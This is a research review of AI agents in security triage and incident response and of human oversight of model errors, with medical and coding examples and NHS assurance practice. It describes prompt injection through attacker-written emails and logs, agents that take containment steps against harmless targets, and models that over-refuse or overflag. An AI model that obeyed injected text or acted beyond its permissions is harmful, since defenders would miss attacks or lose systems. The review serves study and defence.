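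Microsoft sells an agent that sorts suspicious emails and closes the ones it classifies as harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested it for the company with 167 professional analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the top. A third group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to test the effect of wrong ones.

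With automatic closing and an agent that made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without AI. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent had cleared.

Automatic closing is riskier when the agent makes mistakes. Analysts without AI found 79% of the malicious emails. Analysts working with an agent that caught 80% of them and closed the rest found 70%, though this difference could be due to chance. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Bono concludes that showing people the cleared emails is of little use, because people tend to agree with the agent.

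But those analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent missed. If they had reviewed everything, they would have found about 81% of the malicious emails instead of 70%. Automatic closing therefore saves a lot of time, but with an agent of this accuracy it lets through about 11 more of every 100 malicious emails.

### Why agents close real alerts

Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a network, 225 of which came from an attack. The agent started with one alert and had to search the logs for anything else it needed. They compared five common agent designs, all running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest design did best, but it still wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

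Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. An agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that the agent looked at the wrong computer or the wrong hour. Two of the designs had the agent review its own verdict, which corrected 41 wrong decisions but made 211 correct ones wrong. In one of these designs, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence.

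The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system can close an alert only with positive evidence that the event was harmless or after a thorough search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone did almost as well as all three, so the debate between agents may not be the main reason for the improvement.

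About 95% of the alerts that the system passed on came from real attacks, but so did 18% of all the alerts in the test. If only 10 of 10,000 daily alerts came from real attacks, the system would send analysts about 127 alerts a day at the same error rates, and only 8% of those would be real. At 11 cents per alert, checking all 10,000 would cost about $1,100 a day.

The researchers had adjusted the system's instructions using other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped it. But it also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a recording of a different attack. A missed alert is also less serious than a missed attack. Nearly all of the 225 alerts came from the intruder's noisy early scanning, and a team that investigated one might well find the rest. The later stages matter more, but the test included few alerts from them. Only two came from the intruder gaining greater control of a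 computer, and the new system missed one.

### Following an attack through the logs

Once an alert looks real, analysts have to work out what the intruder did. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests part of this work. The researchers ran malicious programs on an isolated computer, recorded what happened and asked models 609 multiple-choice questions about the records. The models got 23% to 34% right. On questions about published threat reports, they got 43% to 53% right with the pages as images, and scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the text.

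Each question had up to ten options, and a model got credit only if it selected every correct one and no others. A model that selected only three of four correct options scored zero, so the scores understate how much of the evidence the models interpreted correctly.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft benchmark, gave models more freedom to investigate. The researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and stored the logs in a database with 57 tables. The model received some details of an alert and a question about a related one, and had to write its own database searches to find the answer. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer that contained a useful clue scored part of a point. On 589 questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.293 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606.

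Models do far worse when nobody tells them where to start. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), agents had to search 75,000 to 135,000 log records and flag the exact time of every malicious event. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the events on average. A real team doesn't need every event, because one can be enough to start an investigation. But a high score on questions about a known alert doesn't mean that a model can find an attack unprompted.

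*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a better result from 794 simulated cases. Its agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false ones. The rejection rate is within the 70% to 80% range the paper gives for human analysts, but it would be too low for the first stage of triage. In the example with 10,000 alerts, the agent would pass on about 2,660 harmless ones a day. It could still be useful for the smaller number that remain after a first filter.

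None of these benchmarks has results for the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better.

### Analysts at work

Some evidence suggests that models speed up real security work. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that centres that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot resolved incidents in about 30% less time. The centres chose whether to adopt it, so other changes may explain part of the gain, and Microsoft was again studying its own product.

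*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) offers more independent evidence from a university's security operations centre. Two researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an agent that searched the logs and drafted reports. In the final four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 live cases. They kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based on how long they said the work took by hand.

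Most of the disagreements arose because the agent was too cautious. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Thurner and colleagues heard of a similar mistake, in which a model kept flagging a company's backups as theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Teams can reduce such errors by giving the model information about their systems and routines.

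In seven cases, the agent classified an alert as malicious but the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent. That alert linked to a background page about a known malicious program, and the agent reported the program as if it were on the computer.

The study cannot show how many attacks the agent missed. Analysts chose which cases to give the agent and saw its reasoning before they decided, and nobody independently repeated the investigations. If the agent and the analyst both wrongly called an attack harmless, the case would count as agreement.

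### Wrong names and vulnerability numbers

Threat reports describe who carried out past attacks and which vulnerabilities the attackers used. Analysts consult them to decide what to patch and to predict what an intruder might do next. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models from 2024 on 350 real reports, which averaged about 3,000 words.

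The models found 87% to 90% of the relevant vulnerability numbers, but about 30% of the numbers they listed were wrong. This may be partly because a report on one attack often mentions others, so a model can pick out a genuine number that belongs to a different attack. A team that relies on that number may patch the wrong program first.

The models did much worse when they had to answer from memory. Given an attack group's name and a short description, they named the right country 70% to 78% of the time. At most 21% of the vulnerability numbers they linked to a group were right. Blaming the wrong country or group can lead a team to look for methods that the intruder isn't using.

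Mezzi and colleagues also gave the models the same input ten times. The average scores varied little, by up to about three percentage points when the models read reports and six when they answered from memory. But a model's advice can change even when its score doesn't, for example if it finds one vulnerability and misses another, then does the reverse the next time.

GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. The researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer. They then measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A perfect score is 0, and GPT-4o scored 0.28 for vulnerability numbers in reports. A model that was 95% confident in every answer but right only 67% of the time would get that score, and software that accepted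 any answer above 90% confidence would accept all of that model's wrong answers.

### Advice that makes an attack worse

Containment can do harm even when the attack is real. Restarting a computer may stop an intruder's program but erase the only record of it, which is held in memory. Disconnecting the wrong server can stop a hospital's booking system while the intruder carries on elsewhere. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) defines a hallucinated action as one that does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task. By that definition, shutting down an unrelated system is a hallucinated action even if the system exists and the command works.

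*OpenSec* (2026) tested each agent on 40 simulated incidents and let it take containment steps itself. All the agents identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too.

| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment step | Incidents with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% |

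Sonnet had a lower error rate mostly because it acted less often. It took a wrong step in 72% of the incidents where it acted, compared with 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. The models looked up trusted evidence about the target before only about four in ten of their containment steps. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

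*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended 89% of the steps that human defenders had taken, and 76% of its recommendations matched something they had done. However, these are averages over three short periods within one 16-minute stretch, with 11 recommendations in all. The comparison also assumes that the defenders made the right choices.

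The harm from a wrong step depends on whether the team can reverse it. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account was not a big problem, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. A manager worried more about blocking a business partner or isolating a critical server. As with coding agents, a team could require a person's approval only for steps that are hard to reverse.

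Few cases of harm from a model's advice during a real attack are public. One of the clearest is in *Codex Red*, an account by the security company Huntress of a developer who used OpenAI's Codex to deal with intruders on a Linux computer. Someone had installed a program that generated cryptocurrency, which made the fan run loudly. According to Huntress, Codex helped hide symptoms such as the noise but didn't fully remove the threat. Its commands also filled the records with activity that Huntress' analysts had to separate from the intruders' activity. The developer might have done no better alone, but a quieter computer could have made the problem seem solved.

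A model can also fail by refusing to help. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* reports that during a breach in 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, could not use leading models to analyse the malicious code because of the models' safety restrictions. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which they could download and run themselves. A team that plans to rely on a model in an emergency should check beforehand that it will analyse malicious code.

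### Text that attackers write

In health care and programming, most of the text a model reads comes from people who want a correct answer, but in security work some of it comes from the attacker. The attacker writes the suspicious email and may choose file names and other text that end up in the logs. In a prompt injection attack, the model treats some of that text as an instruction. The result could be a false summary, a harmful containment step or a real attack marked as harmless. Many of the practitioners in the study by Thurner and colleagues brought up such attacks without being asked.

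In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why this weakness is hard to remove. A parameterized query prevents SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the material it should examine as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which part is data and training the model to follow only the rest, but the model still has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

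He recommends limiting the damage instead, with ordinary software controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. A model that reads a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would. The university's agent was similarly restricted, as it could search the logs but not change anything. Narrow permissions also limit the damage when coding agents make mistakes that no attacker caused.

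Read-only access gives less protection in triage, because a wrong verdict may be all the attacker needs. If the tool closes alerts itself, tricking it into labelling an attack harmless could be enough to keep people from noticing the attack. A 95% catch rate measured on attacks without such deception may not hold against attacks designed to mislead the model. A team can reduce this risk with fixed rules that send the most serious kinds of alert to a person, regardless of the model's verdict.

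## Whether the person in charge catches the error

Sending an alert to a person helps only if that person notices when the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst reads a model's explanation that a login from Singapore is harmless because the employee is travelling. To catch a mistake, the analyst needs some reason to doubt a plausible answer and has to know what the use of a stolen password looks like in the logs. The analyst also needs a few minutes to check another source, such as the employee's calendar, because the explanation can make sense even if the employee is not in Singapore.

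Time is often what people checking a model's answers lack most. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose 91% in teams that use AI heavily. People may also have only a general reason to doubt the answers. In ISC2's survey, 89% of security professionals had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, but knowing this does not help an analyst decide which answers to distrust.

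### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

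Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the drop in the three altered cases was about 28 points.

The trial compared the second group with doctors who got good advice, not with doctors who got none. It therefore can't separate the effect of being misled in some cases from the effect of losing the help that correct advice would have given. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped without being enough.

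An experiment with another kind of AI suggests that experience gives some protection against wrong answers. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

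People catch more errors in some settings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of older software that reads heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. They evidently caught most of the errors, but patients still received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

### Developers who were too confident

The best-known experiment on developers, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 47 people, mostly students, worked on a set of short programming tasks, 33 of them with access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. In a task that involved adding a name to a database, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code that allowed SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others.

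On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Within the group with the assistant, those who wrote insecure code trusted it more. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code.

The 7% is one person out of 14. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance. Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who used AI to write C code, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). So the effect on security was uncertain even then, and Codex is now long out of date.

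Newer work also finds misplaced confidence. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines that stop a program if its result breaks a rule. Each programmer saw ten short functions with assertions written by older GPT models and judged whether each assertion was correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, so they couldn't use it to decide which answers to check again.

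These were exercises in an online survey. Developers may take more care with code they have to maintain, and many say they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving a change written by AI than one written by a person. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

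Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the code as AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

To catch an omission, the reader has to think of the missing item unprompted. Kaufman and Murali describe a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set limit. A model wrote an assertion to test the function, but it checks the answer only when the function returns "yes". A broken function that always returned "no" would pass. A programmer could read every part of the assertion carefully and still not notice that the check for "no" answers is missing.

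A model's answer also draws attention to whatever it mentions. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with hidden flaws. Developers who started from a review by GPT-4 kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the places it had pointed out. They found a larger number of minor flaws than developers working alone, but not of serious flaws, and they saved no time. One respondent to a survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that reviewers would assume "the bot would have written it" if there were any other problem.

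A list of options can have a similar effect on doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When the model's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five still chose it 63% to 80% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis without detailed reasoning followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model made different mistakes in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

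### Rare errors and approval fatigue

If an answer takes ten minutes to check and one in 200 is seriously wrong, even a reviewer who never misses an error will spend an average of about 33 hours checking for each one found. The correct answers in between make the next check seem less worthwhile.

Trusting a tool that is usually right also helps most of the time. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the agent cleared 20 emails in each queue, 19 of them harmless. Analysts who saw its verdicts missed the malicious email far more often than analysts without AI, but they recognised 86% of the harmless ones, compared with 65%. At these rates, seeing the verdicts led to about four more correct decisions per queue and 0.3 more missed attacks. An analyst who wanted to be right as often as possible would follow the agent, even though a single missed email can let an intruder in.

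The same analysts were more sceptical of the agent's alarms. They accepted 54% of its false alarms, close to the 48% of the same emails that analysts without AI misjudged. Bono had told them that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time. They may have been more careful with alarms because of the lower figure, but the time they spent on alarms could also explain the result.

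In most experiments, participants see far more errors than a good tool makes in practice. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study were wrong, as was half of the advice given to one group in the Pakistani trial. Frequent errors give participants reason to become suspicious, so people at work may catch a smaller share of the errors they see.

Approval fatigue, which leads people to accept a coding agent's requests without reading them, is a related problem. The evidence is mostly practitioners' own reports. When Thurner and colleagues asked security staff to assess five risks of language models, they rated over-reliance highest, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion and habit, and said that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. Interviews with 25 people can't show how often this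 leads to a mistake.

When an agent asks for permission less often, people have more time to check each request. If it asks 200 times a day and each request gets 30 seconds, the checks take 100 minutes. If it asks only about the five commands that nobody can reverse, people can spend 20 minutes on each in the same total time.

### Loss of skill

If experience helps people catch errors, a tool that stops them from gaining it could make them worse at checking over time. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that security centres might raise a generation that can't work without language models, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others considered models most useful for junior staff.

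There is little direct evidence that language models erode professional skill. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes warnings about trainees' reasoning to opinion pieces and surveys. The mammogram experiment compared readers with different amounts of experience but did not follow them over time, and its simulated tool was not a chatbot.

Some short-term evidence suggests that people gain skill from using a language model rather than lose it. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 58 non-experts look for phishing emails or network intrusions, both alone and with a language model. They found signs that people learned from the model and did better when they later worked without it. Clinicians at Penda's Kenyan clinics also seemed to learn from their tool. But participants in the phishing task judged only six emails each,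 so their results can't show the effect of years of use. An employer could measure loss of skill by testing staff without the tool before they start using it and again a year later.

### What helps people check

A warning about a specific answer seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each doctor assessed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and a green, amber or red light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show how much the benchmark result and the light each contributed, and the light's reliability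 depends on the three models' ratings.

Forming an opinion before seeing the model's answer gives a person something to compare it with, but the evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy improved. No group saw the chatbot's answer first, so the study doesn't show whether the order mattered. In the phishing trial, analysts who never saw the agent's verdict did better on the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared than analysts who saw it. Analysts who decided before seeing the verdict could keep some of that advantage, but they would have to read every email.

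Evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is mixed. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot errors. However, the radiologists who saw this reasoning followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis without detailed reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which accounts for some of the gain.

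Poor explanations raised programmers' confidence in an assertion from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analysis written by a language model did not significantly change how accurately people made decisions using another AI's predictions. Links to sources let readers check an answer against independent material, but they help only readers who open them.

Checklists are an obvious remedy for omissions because they list what an answer should contain. Penda's clinics had a system of simple reminders before AI Consult, but the clinics also made other improvements, so nobody can tell how much the reminders helped.

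Having a second model check for errors is cheap, but it misses many of them. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework. The models could run the code and write their own tests. All 90 changes had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
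|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes. By the researchers' count, about 17 of every 100 Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, and Opus at high effort would let seven or eight of those through. Its reviews cost about nine cents each on average, compared with $50 for half an hour of a developer's time in Haynes's estimate. The results may be too harsh on the models, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. (Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool has a model review every change.)

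Models do better when they know what kind of flaw to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review their own code for security flaws identified 70 of 89 vulnerable samples. The test included no secure samples, so it didn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

Teams can also audit a random sample of answers that reviewers have approved, but rare errors require large samples. If one approved answer in 200 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, and a team would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Teams can measure reviewers' attention with far fewer cases by mixing answers known to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work, as researchers do in experiments.

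### When people reject good advice

People also ignore correct advice, which can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors with and without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors in the NOHARM experiment also left out many of the model's good suggestions.

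In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. They took this as evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. It could also mean that the doctors made little use of its assessments.

Good advice helps in some settings. Dropzone, which makes AI agents for investigating security alerts, studied 148 security professionals and found that they did this work faster and more accurately with AI (Help Net Security, *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't*). Their average confidence was similar with and without it (Virtualization Review, 2025), but an average can't show whether they became less confident when the AI was wrong.

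A human check can make the combined result worse. The agent in Bono's trial flagged every malicious email, but analysts who reviewed its alarms rejected 12% of the correct ones, so together they caught 88%. The analysts also rejected 46% of the false alarms, which avoided needless investigations. A team that worries most about missed attacks could require analysts to find evidence that an email is harmless before they dismiss the agent's alarm.

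## Testing a tool before and after release

Reviewers miss many of a model's errors, so an organisation needs to know how often and in what way a tool is wrong before people rely on it. Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a tool for a stated use.

Suppose a health service wants to offer a chatbot that tells adults how urgently they need care for a new symptom. A careful team would work in roughly this order:

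1. State the intended use. This chatbot is for adults with a new symptom, so it should turn away questions about children or medicines.
2. List the ways it could hurt someone, such as telling a person with a heart attack to stay at home.
3. Set a tolerable rate for each kind of harm. The service might accept one missed emergency in 1,000, but one needless hospital visit for every ten people without an emergency.
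4. Test the chatbot against those rates.
5. Restrict it where it does badly. If it is unreliable on chest pain, a fixed rule can send everyone with chest pain to a nurse.
6. Release it in stages, perhaps at one clinic first.
7. Monitor it by reading a sample of chats and phoning some of the users afterwards.
8. Report incidents to the maker and to other organisations that use it, and add any new kind of harm to the list.

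The team should decide which error rates are acceptable before it sees any results, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept whatever the test produces. Current practice is a useful guide. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 500 would improve on a phone service whose nurses miss one in 200, but would make the service worse if the nurses miss only one in 2,000.

### Safety cases and hazard logs

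The NHS in England has two standards for this work. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and focus groups it held in 2025 named AI as one of the gaps.

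In the process described in NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the maker and the adopting organisation each appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with training in clinical risk. The maker assesses the product, and the adopting organisation then assesses how it will set up and use it. Both keep a hazard log, which lists each way the product could harm a patient, the measures against it and the risk that remains. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe to release. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. They must address the risks of a particular product in a particular setting, while a simple compliance check is based on the assumption that a product is safe if it meets certain technical standards.

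This invented entry shows what a log for the symptom chatbot might contain. The scores follow the risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which combines likelihood and consequence into a number from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot advises home care for a person who needs an emergency department |
| Possible causes | The user leaves out a symptom or repeats false reassurance; the chatbot holds on to an earlier diagnosis |
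| Possible harm | Late treatment of a heart attack, leading to death |
| Existing controls | A notice that the chatbot is not a doctor |
| Initial risk | Consequence major, likelihood medium: 3 |
| Further controls | Fixed questions about danger signs before any advice; a rule outside the model that displays the emergency number if the user reports one |
| Evidence | Results on emergency cases; a test that the rule works in every version of the app |
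| Remaining risk | Consequence major, likelihood very low: 2 |
| Owner and review | Clinical safety officer, after every model update and every reported miss |

A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. The "major" category covers the death of one patient, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake with many patients. If the team expects several deaths, the consequence is "catastrophic", and the score rises to 4 before the new controls and to 3 after them. A score of 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical.

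Likelihood is ambiguous too. In the matrix, "low" means that something could occur but usually will not. One missed emergency in 1,000 fits that description for a single patient, but a service that handles 10,000 emergencies a year would expect ten misses. The log should therefore state whether the likelihood is per patient or per year. Even the standard headings cause trouble. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* reports that people interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. (Safehand runs courses on the standards.)

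Many NHS organisations cannot show that they have done this work. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them. Among the digital tools with assurance data, 17.3% had a safety case under both standards and 70.1% had none. These figures cover all digital tools, not just AI, and a tool without the documents may still be safe. But no central body checks compliance, so a hospital that buys a chatbot should ask to see the maker's safety case and hazard log.

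### What software and security teams do instead

Outside fields such as aviation and medical devices, software teams rarely write safety cases, which argue that a whole product is safe. They may start with a threat model, which lists what an attacker could try and which parts of the program are exposed. They usually check each change with automated tests and a code review.

Some teams also set a tolerable rate of failure. If a service aims to handle 99.9% of requests correctly, the other 0.1% is its error budget. A team that has used up the budget stops adding features until the service is stable again. Security operations centres can replay recorded attacks, or have colleagues stage harmless ones, and count how many the tool detects. The result applies only to the kinds of attack that the team tested.

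These methods work best when a team can undo a mistake. A faulty update that breaks a search page for 1% of users for ten minutes reveals a bug and does little harm. A health service cannot undo a missed heart attack, so it needs more evidence before release.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model knows the medicine | Whether it copes with a patient who leaves out facts |
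| Rubric benchmark, which scores answers against a list of criteria | Whether an answer makes the right points and avoids listed errors | What the reader does next, and errors nobody listed |
| Simulated users | How the tool handles a conversation, at low cost | How real people behave (simulated patients did far better than real ones in the UK trial) |
| Real users with invented cases | Whether people choose better with the tool | Whether they would do the same when ill or frightened |
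| Silent running | How often the tool is wrong on real cases as they arrive | How staff or patients would respond to its answers |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, and the effect of later versions |

In silent running, the tool receives the same cases as the staff, but nobody acts on its answers. The team later compares those answers with the staff's decisions. This can uncover practical problems that a benchmark would miss, such as test results that reach the tool an hour late. Silent running suits tools that read records or alerts. A chatbot for patients is harder to test this way, because it may ask questions that the nurse did not ask in the recorded call.

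These tests should use the finished product, including its instructions and search tools. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration proposes testing a device as deployed and "not the foundation model standing alone". The product and the model alone can score very differently. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 questions from clinicians, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

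### What a HealthBench score means

OpenAI's original HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer can earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. An answer's score is its total points divided by the highest total possible.

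Suppose answers to a question about warfarin are scored out of 40 points. One answer earns 36 points but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous double dose, which leaves it with 28 (70%). It still scores higher than a safe but brief answer that earns 24 (60%). A team that has set a tolerable rate for dangerous advice needs to count the answers that contain it, because the average score does not show how many there are.

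*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, which have 2.5 billion monthly users. In September 2026 the researchers entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points under criteria written by doctors, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. That rate doesn't apply to health questions in general, because it covers only questions for which doctors had anticipated a bad answer. The low completeness score is partly due to the format, since the doctors wrote the criteria for conversational replies, not search summaries.

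On HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, below several models. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to find weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The scores therefore aren't estimates of how well models or doctors do in ordinary work. OpenAI also built the benchmark and ran its own models on it.

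### How many cases are enough

Suppose the chatbot handles n emergencies in a test and misses none. If its true rate of missed emergencies is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

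p ≈ 3/n

Testing 100 cases without a miss rules out miss rates above about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the chatbot misses one, the team needs about 4,700 cases in total, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A team that expects a few failures should plan a larger test from the start.

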